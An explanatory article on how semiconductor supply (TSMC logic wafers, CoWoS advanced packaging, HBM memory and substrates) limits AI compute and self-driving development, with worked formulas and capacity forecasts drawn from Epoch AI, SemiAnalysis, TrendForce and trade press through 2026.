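# How semiconductor supply limits the growth of AI and self-driving vehicles, and how to forecast the compute it allows

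## What an AI chip is made of and why its supply matters

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip package built to do the arithmetic of neural networks, the mathematical models behind chatbots, image generators and driving software. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. Most of them are in data centres, where a single AI project can use tens or hundreds of thousands.

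Very few firms can make these chips. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all the advanced ones, three companies make most of the memory inside them, and one Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Self-driving cars depend on these suppliers both for the data centres where developers train driving software and for the computer in each car that runs it. New chip factories take years to build, so the suppliers' output limits how fast AI and self-driving can grow.

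### From blank wafer to running server

Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, is easy to follow through production because it has few parts. According to IFP, an American think tank, it contains one logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and six stacks of fast memory.

Grunewald and Phenicie report in *How AI Chips Are Made* that design comes first and takes a year or longer. Engineers design a chip for one particular process node, meaning one generation of chipmaking technology. Nodes have names in nanometres, such as TSMC's 3-nanometre family, N3, but the names don't correspond to any measured size on the chip. The designer works from a kit of technical data that the factory supplies for its node, so a designer whose factory is full cannot just send the same files to another one. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the leading designer, accounted for about half of all accelerators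 sold by the end of 2025 and over 66% of their combined computing capacity. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest.

Arena's *Teaching Sand to Think* describes how manufacturers melt purified silicon, form it into a single crystal, slice the crystal and polish the slices until they are almost perfectly flat. The crystal is a cylinder, so each slice is a thin disc, called a wafer, which measures 300 mm across for advanced chips.

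A chip factory, or fab, then builds the circuits on the wafer in layers. Its machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern of ultraviolet light onto it, wash away part of the coating and etch the material underneath. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or deposit metal for the wiring. A modern chip can have a hundred layers. Grunewald and Phenicie count hundreds of steps in the whole process, while Arena counts thousands.

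To print the finest patterns, the fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. The great majority of the fabs belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which produces the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Huawei, the main exception, now relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

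A finished wafer carries many copies of the same circuit. Technicians test the copies and cut the wafer into dies, each with one copy. The yield is the share of dies that work. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and 45 work, the yield is 75%, and the fab has to process a third more wafers than it would if every die worked. Improving the yield raises output without new machines, so it is one of the few quick ways to get more chips out of an existing factory.

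The memory comes from different factories. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Manufacturers stack DRAM dies and run vertical connections through the silicon so that a large amount of data can leave the stack at once. HBM is the most expensive component of an accelerator. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's HBM, and they also supply the memory for phones, cars and games consoles.

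Advanced packaging joins the logic die and the memory. The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which places them next to the logic die on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base that connects it to a circuit board. TSMC's main version is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. It has been in volume production since 2012 (TSMC's *CoWoS* page), long before chatbots made it scarce. Packaging has its own yield, and failures are expensive because one fault can ruin a good logic die along with six good memory stacks. A fault can waste even more in newer accelerators, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded the H200, have two logic dies each (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*).

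Server manufacturers and the large cloud companies build the packages into servers. A standard server in the H100 and H200 generation held eight accelerators. The most common Blackwell system is a rack of 72, with one general-purpose processor (CPU) for every two accelerators. A data centre also needs network switches, storage, cooling and a lot of electrical power. Epoch AI estimated that the components of accelerators from four large designers cost roughly \$53 billion in 2025, excluding all the surrounding equipment. Accelerators can also sit unused for some time after delivery, so the number of chips sold is always somewhat higher than the number in use.

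### Why the number of chips matters

Training a neural network is largely a matter of multiplying and adding up enormous tables of numbers. In 2020 researchers who studied language models found that the models' errors fell along a smooth, predictable curve as developers increased three things together: the size of the model, the data and the amount of computation. That finding turned computation into something a developer could plan around. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model, and a simple product gives it:

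**training compute = number of chips × speed × utilisation × time**

Speed here means the operations per second on the chip's datasheet. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that this figure is a peak. Real work falls short of it because parts of the chip sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that a training run achieves. For example, 100,000 Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations if they ran at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The total is proportional to the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the running time, so doubling any one of these doubles it.

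Developers have increased several of the terms at once. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of past growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer training runs and 27% to faster chips. Because the terms multiply, these shares make sense only on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold increase split in these proportions would mean about 2.5 times as many chips, running 2.1 times as long, with each chip 1.9 times as fast.

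The first term will probably account for more of the growth in future. Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who trains for two years ends up with a model built on two-year-old chips and ideas. Chips are still getting faster, but much of the past gain came from making arithmetic less precise. Designers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and even 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Further gains will have to come from better circuits and more silicon, and the extra silicon has to come from the same fabs.

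Developers use AI chips for large training runs, experiments, and serving. Experiments are the many smaller runs in which researchers try out an idea before they commit a large cluster to it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* treats these experiments as essential to further progress, alongside large-scale training. Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer users. An accelerator can generally do any of these jobs, so a company with a fixed stock has to divide it among them, and serving a popular product leaves fewer chips for research. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that chips and computing time made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies whose accounts allow a breakdown.

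### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Accelerators differ so much in speed that forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of simply counting chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.32 H100e. The compute stock is the total H100e of all installed chips.

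The unit counts arithmetic but not memory. The H100 and the H200 contain the same logic die, and Epoch AI counts them one for one. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

The H200's larger and faster memory makes a large difference when serving users. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip must read all of the model's weights (its learned numbers) and the stored context of the conversation. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* describes this step as limited by memory speed for that reason. If a model's weights fill 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them at most 48 times a second and an H200 about 69 times, however much spare computing power either chip has.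 Memory capacity matters even more, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for many users at once, provided that all their conversations fit in memory too. After loading the model, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left for conversations and the H200 has 71.

Li (2026), in *Inference Performance Index*, set out a measure for Epoch AI that includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Its results can differ widely from those of arithmetic alone. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, does about 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic of an H100 but has roughly 25 times its serving capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's total capacity for serving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in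 a year, while total 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

These serving figures are estimates of potential throughput for one demanding workload, in which every request carries a context of 262,000 tokens. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Even allowing for that gap, a forecast in H100e will badly understate growth in the number of users and agents that the stock can serve. H100e is a much safer unit for training, because arithmetic is the larger part of that work and H100e measures the speed term in the training formula.

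### The two kinds of chip behind a self-driving car

A driving model is a neural network that turns readings from cameras and other sensors into decisions about steering and braking. Developers train it in data centres on recorded and simulated driving, using the same accelerators that train chatbots, and the same formula for training compute applies. The finished model is then installed in every car, where a computer (a processor with its own memory) runs it many times a second. This computer has to be in the car because a radio link to a distant data centre can drop out or lag by a tenth of a second, in which time a car at motorway speed travels about three metres.

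Training a given model takes the same number of accelerators whether a company has a thousand cars on the road or a million, but every car needs its own in-vehicle computer. That computer normally has a much smaller processor than a training accelerator and uses ordinary DRAM, with no HBM or CoWoS packaging. A shortage of CoWoS packaging can therefore slow the development of driving software without stopping car production, whereas a shortage of DRAM can delay the cars themselves.

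### The binding constraint

An accelerator is useless with a part missing, so production grows only as fast as the slowest stage. An accelerator of the H200 type needs one logic die and six HBM stacks. If suppliers can deliver 100 working dies, 540 stacks and enough packaging capacity for 120 accelerators in a month, output is 90, because there are only enough stacks for 90. Memory is then the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets output at that moment, and another 50 dies would go into storage. If the memory makers raise their deliveries to 660 stacks, enough for 110 accelerators, output rises only to 100, because the logic dies have become the constraint.

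When buyers bid up the price of the scarce part, for a while this mostly affects who gets it. Supply increases only after the lead time, the interval between ordering new capacity and getting output from it, which varies by production stage. The constraint also moves as suppliers respond, and since 2023 it has shifted from packaging towards logic wafers and memory.

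## Advanced packaging: the main limit from 2023 to 2025

Packaging was the first stage of production to run short in the AI boom. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reports in its bulletin *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) that demand for CoWoS packaging has exceeded supply since 2023.

### How CoWoS joins logic and memory

The full name, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, follows the order of the steps. TSMC first makes an interposer wafer, which carries many copies of the same wiring pattern and does no computing. Vertical connections through the interposer carry power and signals between its top and underside. Machines then bond tested logic dies and HBM stacks side by side onto each copy with thousands of tiny solder bumps. The packager then cuts the wafer into assemblies and solders each one to a substrate, a larger board whose coarser wiring spreads the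 connections far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board. Conventional packaging skips the interposer but, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory for a modern AI chip.

The original version, CoWoS-S, uses one continuous piece of silicon as the interposer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use CoWoS-L, whose interposer is an organic wiring layer with small silicon bridges embedded only where the dies need very dense connections.

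Chipmakers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²), the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (Tom's Hardware) reports that TSMC now mass-produces packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 9.5 for 2027 and 14 for 2028. If the interposers are square and the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, a wafer has room for ten interposers of 5.5 reticles, five of 9.5 or three of 14.

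A larger package holds more logic and memory, so computing power per wafer falls much less than the number of packages. It still falls because large squares waste more of a round wafer's edge. A wafer fits ten interposers of 5.5 reticles, which use 55 reticles of its area, but only three of 14 reticles, which use 42. TSMC is working on a version of CoWoS called CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels. The Taiwanese news report *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* (聯合新聞網) quotes an investment advisory firm that thinks it is too early to say whether volume production will start in 2028 or 2029.

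Packages fail when a solder joint doesn't connect, or when the assembly warps because silicon and the substrate expand by different amounts as they heat up. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the yield of CoWoS-S at 95% to 99%. CoWoS-L started lower, and a change to one of the masks (the templates for the wiring) fixed the problem by late 2024. The number of packaging wafers that a production run needs is:

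**packaging wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)**

At ten packages per wafer and a 98% yield, making a million accelerators takes about 102,000 wafers and scraps about 20,000 packages, along with their dies and memory. At a 90% yield, it would take 111,000 wafers and scrap 111,000 packages. TSMC says its yield is more than 98% at a size of 5.5 reticles.

### Epoch AI's study of 2025 supply

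To find out which components were scarce in 2025, Epoch AI compared the amount of each that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used with the amount produced worldwide.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relied on estimates from the trade press and analysts: 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. It drew straight lines between these points to get monthly figures. It estimated logic supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from 3- and 5-nanometre wafers by estimated wafer prices, then scaling up on the assumption that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity. It measured HBM in dollars, starting from the memory maker Micron's estimates that the total market was \$18 billion in 2024 and \$35 billion in 2025.

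The components in an accelerator sold in December were made months earlier, when capacity was smaller. Epoch AI therefore shifted the supply window back by about 16 weeks for logic and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. With this shift, the supply available for chips sold in 2025 was roughly 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers, 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers and \$31.6 billion of HBM. Without it, Epoch AI would have overestimated supply and therefore underestimated each designer's share.

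To estimate demand, Epoch AI added Nvidia's and AMD's unsold stock to its own estimates of chip sales, because unsold chips have also used packaging capacity. It converted the totals into wafers and memory using each chip's die size, memory capacity and yields.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It gave each input a triangular distribution, which is defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. The simulation drew a random value for each input from its distribution, calculated the shares, and repeated this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the uncertainty interval. This interval accounts for the known uncertainties but not for errors outside the chosen ranges, such as a wrong capacity figure that several analysts took from the same source.

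Epoch AI estimated that the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM supply but only about 12% of advanced logic dies, and concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks of 2025. It acknowledged that it inferred chip sales from company revenue, because designers do not report units, and that its die sizes and yields are estimates. It also noted that companies don't disclose what their inventories contain, and that the study leaves out Google's and Amazon's inventories, so it probably understates how much those two companies used.

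Epoch AI has since rebuilt the model to run quarterly, with a shorter lag for logic and a more detailed treatment of inventory. It now estimates that the four designers used about 87% of CoWoS capacity, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic in 2025. They used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Their share of HBM meanwhile rose to 97%.

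Outside estimates mostly agree with the new model. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. They differ more on Google's chips in 2025, for which Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers and JP Morgan 96,000, but JP Morgan's figure covers all packaging for Google's design partner Broadcom and may include other customers.

### What a high share proves

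AI chips can take a high share of a component's supply without that component being a bottleneck. HBM is the clearest case. Epoch AI measured its supply by sales, and hardly anyone except AI chip designers buys it, so they would account for most of the sales even if half the production lines stood idle. Evidence of a memory shortage has to come from elsewhere, such as suppliers having sold their whole output in advance.

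The CoWoS figure is better evidence because it compares use with capacity. A share of 99% means that the lines were practically full, if the capacity estimate is right. That estimate may be slightly off, because in many of the simulation's draws for early 2025, the four designers used more packaging than existed. Full lines alone also don't prove that more packaging would have meant more accelerators, since memory might have run out at nearly the same point. The sequence of events makes the case convincing. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, repeatedly said that CoWoS was sold out. When the company added capacity in 2025, the packaging share fell and the memory share rose, as expected if the binding constraint had shifted from packaging to memory.

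TSMC was using the other 88% of its logic capacity to make chips for phones, PCs and network equipment, so it wasn't spare. Epoch AI calls logic a "softer" constraint for 2024 and 2025 because AI designers could outbid those customers for wafers. They had few other customers to outbid for CoWoS, so they had to wait for new lines. Outbidding others for wafers has become harder since accelerators began moving to N3, which is also in short supply.

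### How TSMC expanded

Packaging lines are cheaper than logic fabs and quicker to equip. CoWoS needs no EUV machines, which cost more than \$150 million each according to equipment vendors quoted by TrendForce (2026). *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives a lead time of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment. TSMC also saved construction time by buying a factory in Tainan from the display maker Innolux.

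The expansion has exceeded some forecasts. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported a projection of 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. By July 2026, equipment makers were expecting more than 130,000, according to *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The equipment makers described TSMC's target of about 200,000 for 2027 as a minimum, and optimists expected 240,000 to 260,000. The investment advisory firm quoted by 聯合新聞網 forecasts only 180,000 for the end of 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) cites a Taiwanese press figure of 260,000 for the end of 2028.

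| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month at TSMC | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | about 130,000 | 东方财富网, TecnoAndroid |
| 2027 | 180,000–260,000 | 聯合新聞網 (low), 东方财富网 (high) |
| 2028 | 220,000–260,000 | 聯合新聞網 (low), TecnoAndroid (high) |

These are all outside estimates. TSMC itself gives only a growth rate of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce's report on the company's May 2026 symposium. Five years of 80% growth would multiply capacity by about 19.

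Even so, packaging remained tight throughout 2026. In June, TrendForce forecast that the gap between CoWoS demand and supply would narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year, according to techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. A month later, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". In late November the lines were still full and TSMC was giving accelerators priority over other chips, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). So packaging is no longer the one obvious limit, as it was in early 2025, but TSMC has no spare capacity.

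Whether the shortage ends in 2027 depends on which capacity forecast is right. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a DIGITIMES estimate that TSMC's customers will need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers that year. If capacity rises steadily from 130,000 wafers a month to 180,000 during the year, TSMC can process about 1.86 million, which is 14% too few. If capacity instead reaches 260,000 a month, TSMC can process about 2.34 million, enough to meet the estimated demand.

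### Outside packagers and Intel's EMIB

Customers who can't get enough CoWoS have turned to specialist packaging companies, mainly Taiwan's ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor of the United States. These firms help accelerator production indirectly by packaging many of the server CPUs, such as AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, that would otherwise take up capacity at TSMC. DIGITIMES expects demand for their CoWoS-like processes to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 level. TSMC will still package about 86% of that year's high-end accelerators.

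Some published totals make the outside capacity look larger than this. In June, TrendForce relayed an estimate that these firms would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, bringing the industry close to 200,000 in 2026. But the DIGITIMES figures imply demand of only about 85,000 wafers at ASE, SPIL and Amkor in all of 2026, or about 7,000 a month. A forecaster shouldn't simply add the 50,000 to 60,000 to TSMC's capacity and convert the sum into accelerators.

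Intel's alternative, EMIB, replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges inside the substrate that connect neighbouring dies, so the size of a round wafer doesn't limit the size of the package. TecnoAndroid reports estimates that the newest version, EMIB-T, will provide the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use a simpler version for some Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google to adopt EMIB-T for its TPU v9 in the first half of 2028. EMIB therefore added little to accelerator supply in 2026. Wei still welcomed it, because more packaging capacity elsewhere lets TSMC sell more logic wafers.

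Nvidia is paying for some of the new capacity. Reuters' *Nvidia, Amkor strike $1.5 billion chip packaging deal* (2026) describes a July agreement under which Nvidia pays in advance for Amkor's expansion in the United States. A further deal in October brought the total to nearly \$3 billion, according to Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026). Nvidia is also investing billions of dollars in new SPIL lines that will make interposers and assemble and test packages. SPIL should have all of that capacity ready by mid-2029, so the delivery time for machines is a poor guide to how long a large expansion takes. The new lines belong in a forecast of world supply but not in one for Google or Amazon, because SPIL will reserve them for Nvidia.

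### Substrates and glass cloth

The shortage has spread to the materials underneath the chips. High-end substrates contain T-glass, a glass cloth that expands very little when heated, which helps keep large packages flat. TrendForce reported in April 2026 that Nvidia had secured T-glass and substrates early, while late orders for critical components had left Google and others short of materials and held back their products. Substrates and glass cloth are therefore a plausible limit for some buyers, but there is little evidence that glass cloth alone has held back production, because TrendForce did not separate their effect from that of other missing parts.

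Chip designers are now paying to expand the supply of substrates. Wang (2026), in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*, lists substrates, packaging and testing as investment priorities for AMD and Nvidia. Nvidia's October agreements provide for 2.5 times as much substrate capacity within three years, or about 36% more each year. CoWoS capacity would grow slightly faster, at 41% a year, if it doubled between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. The Taiwanese manufacturer Kinsus plans to expand its substrate capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level, but production at the new site starts only in the second half of 2027, and the full increase is due in the third quarter of 2028. Substrates could therefore limit the supply of accelerators in 2027 even if TSMC meets its packaging targets.

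## Logic wafers: why 3-nanometre capacity ran short

More packaging helps only if there are finished logic dies to package, and by early 2026 there were too few. In January, C.C. Wei told investors that the main bottleneck for AI was TSMC's wafer supply, not electricity (Statementdog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). Two months later, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, called chip fabrication the dominant bottleneck and described CoWoS as tight but easing.

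CoWoS capacity had grown much faster than wafer capacity. TSMC's plans imply about 19 times as much CoWoS capacity in 2027 as in 2022. Its figure for growth in N3 and the older 5-nanometre family together was 25% a year, which would roughly triple their capacity over the same period. An analyst cited that figure on TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, and Wei replied that the company's plans had since grown.

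However, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that CoWoS packaging was still short in September, as were N3 and the newer 2-nanometre process (N2). Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC plans its packaging lines around the number of N3 wafers it will have, since lines without dies would stand idle. If that is right, both stages will stay nearly full, and either can limit production for a few months. In early 2025, adding CoWoS capacity alone allowed much more growth than it would now.

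### Why everyone needed N3 at once

TSMC began selling N3 wafers in 2023, mostly for phones and PCs. The first version had yield problems and cost too much for the improvement it offered, so many customers waited for a simpler version with fewer EUV layers. Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel were the main buyers. Nvidia's accelerators stayed on the 5-nanometre family, which includes the "4NP" process used for Blackwell.

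In 2026 the main accelerator designers converged on N3. Google's TPU v7 was already in production on it during 2025, and Amazon started production of Trainium 3 in early 2026. Nvidia is moving to N3 with Rubin, the GPU generation after Blackwell, although Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin for the rest of the year. AMD already used N3 for its MI350X and is keeping it for parts of the MI400, whose compute dies use N2. The chips that support the accelerators also use N3, including the newest network switches, Nvidia's Vera CPU and the switch that links the GPUs in a rack.

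TrendForce points out that high-end phone and PC processors had not yet moved to N2 in large numbers, so their makers and the new customers wanted the same 3-nanometre wafers. It adds that most designers settle their chip designs one to three years ahead. Few of them could therefore switch to another process by the time the shortage was obvious.

TSMC had not built enough fabs to meet this demand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues. A fab takes two to three years to build and then one to two years to reach mass production (Focus Taiwan, April 2026). A fab that TSMC started in 2025 would therefore add few wafers before 2028.

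TSMC was cautious because fabs are expensive and customers' forecasts are a poor guide to how many it needs. Wei said in July that he believes every customer individually, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because each chief executive plans aggressively. Several designers may be counting on winning the same sales. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks how far its customers' data centres have progressed, so that its chips don't end up in storage. NOWnews reports in *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* that TSMC also used to stop adding capacity to a process once it had reached its target, but is now adding more for N3.

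### How much of N3 goes to AI

SemiAnalysis estimates AI's share of N3 output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares include the CPUs and network chips in AI servers as well as the accelerators. SemiAnalysis has to model them because TSMC doesn't publish its N3 capacity or how much each customer gets.

SemiAnalysis's 60% is a share of N3 wafers alone, whereas Epoch AI's finding that the four big designers used only about 12% of advanced logic in 2025 is a share of all wafers from 3 to 5 nanometres, some 3.2 to 3.5 million. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) puts N3 capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly 2 million a year. Sixty percent of that is 1.2 million wafers, which would be about 36% of Epoch AI's total. The remaining difference between 36% and 12% comes from a year of growth and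 from SemiAnalysis's inclusion of CPUs and network chips, which are not accelerators. Plotting 12% and 60% on the same line would show a fivefold jump, much of it caused by the change in denominator.

AI chips have been able to grow faster than TSMC's capacity by taking a larger share of its wafers. Even if N3 output stayed flat, raising their share from 60% to 86% would give AI designers 43% more wafers, while going from 86% to 100% would add only 16%. Once they have taken most of the phone and PC makers' wafers, their N3 supply can grow only about as fast as TSMC adds capacity.

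TSMC can't add much capacity in the short run because it has run out of cleanroom space, and it needs a finished building before it can install more machines. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that TSMC wouldn't be able to fully meet demand for the next two years. In the meantime, TSMC is getting more out of its existing fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected its N3 lines to run at over 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC was moving some production steps to other fabs.

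TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre machines in Taiwan to N3. This takes some capacity away from AI chips, since Blackwell is made on the 5-nanometre lines. N3 rose from 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, while the 5-nanometre family fell from 33% to 28%, according to TSMC and Toyo Keizai (2026). If wafer revenue grew by 16%, as total revenue did, N3 sales rose by about 28% and 5-nanometre sales fell by about 1%. Some of the N3 increase probably reflects higher prices, since TechNode reported that they were expected to rise 15% in the second half of the year.

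### What phone makers could give up

With no spare cleanroom, the quickest source of extra wafers is another customer. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone processors will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and they calculate what would happen if TSMC gave some of these to AI designers. In their extreme case, phone makers lose 25%:

**437,000 × 0.25 ≈ 109,000 wafers ≈ 0.7 million Rubin GPUs**

That is about six GPUs per wafer. The same wafers would make about 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7s, or 14 per wafer. If phone makers lost only 5%, the gain would be about 100,000 Rubins or 300,000 TPUs.

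Six GPUs per wafer is surprisingly few. About 60 dies of the largest printable size fit on a wafer and a Rubin GPU has two, so at a 75% yield one wafer should supply about 22 GPUs. SemiAnalysis is probably including the wafers for the CPUs, switches and other N3 chips that go with each GPU, and it may be assuming a low yield for a new product. Kandek (2026), in notes on an interview with SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, gives a figure that fits this explanation, about 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt of Rubin GPUs. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, those wafers would make about 350,000 GPUs, each drawing just under 3 kilowatts, which is believable if it includes the GPU's share of the servers, network and cooling. But both figures come from the same firm, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. The figure of six per wafer is suitable only for forecasting complete systems. Applying it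 to wafers that make only GPU dies would understate output by a factor of three or more.

Phone makers might give up far less than a quarter of their wafers. When SemiAnalysis published its estimate, phone makers were still ordering for slight sales growth, although rising memory prices suggested sales would fall by more than 10%. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell by 4% in the second quarter of 2026 but rose by 10% in the third. The rise doesn't show how many N3 wafers phone makers kept, because some of their new processors use N2, which costs more per wafer.

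The extra wafers would also be useless without memory. A Rubin GPU carries eight HBM stacks, so 700,000 extra GPUs would need 5.6 million stacks. If memory makers could supply only 2 million extra stacks, Nvidia could finish 250,000 of those GPUs, and the dies for the other 450,000 would go into storage.

This is close to the real situation. Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026) reports that by late October 2026, Samsung had sold its entire HBM supply for 2027, and SK Hynix had sold out of both HBM and ordinary DRAM through 2029. If TSMC transferred wafers to Nvidia in 2027, Nvidia might have to get the matching memory from stacks that would otherwise have gone to another accelerator designer. Nvidia's output would then rise, but world output would rise by much less than 0.7 million GPUs. Packaging is a smaller obstacle, because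 at ten packages per wafer the GPUs would need about 70,000 CoWoS wafers, a little over two weeks of TSMC's expected capacity at the end of 2026.

### When the new fabs start

TSMC spent \$40.9 billion on fabs and equipment in 2025 and first planned to spend up to \$56 billion in 2026, according to Longport. It raised the 2026 budget to between \$60 billion and \$64 billion in July and kept it there in October. About 70% to 80% of the money is for advanced processes. Wei acknowledged that TSMC is also paying more for its machines, so capacity will grow less than spending.

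TSMC may struggle to spend it all by the end of the year. It had spent \$40.64 billion by the end of September, including \$13.84 billion in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach even \$60 billion, it would have to spend more than \$19 billion in the fourth quarter, 40% more than in the third. Analysts still expect spending to rise in 2027. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) cites forecasts of \$85 billion from Goldman Sachs and \$90 billion from UBS, and an average of \$75 billion in a Bloomberg survey.

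Wei announced in October that TSMC would build one more N3 fab in Tainan, in addition to three already planned. 张 and udn's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) report these dates:

| New N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (TSMC's second fab there) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
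| Japan (TSMC's second fab there) | 2028 |

New fabs don't reach full output immediately, so most N3 wafers in 2027 will still come from existing lines. According to Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026), the Japanese fab will make 15,000 wafers a month. That is only about 9% of TSMC's N3 capacity in mid-2026. The schedule for opening the fabs fits SemiAnalysis's forecast of a two-year shortage, which would last until about when the additional Tainan fab opens.

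TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction or in development, 13 in Taiwan and five or six overseas, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). This count is a poor basis for a wafer forecast because it includes packaging plants and TSMC is spreading the work over several years. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to \$265 billion, but when analysts asked in July for a timetable for the latest \$100 billion, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said there was no firm schedule and that the timing would depend on the market.

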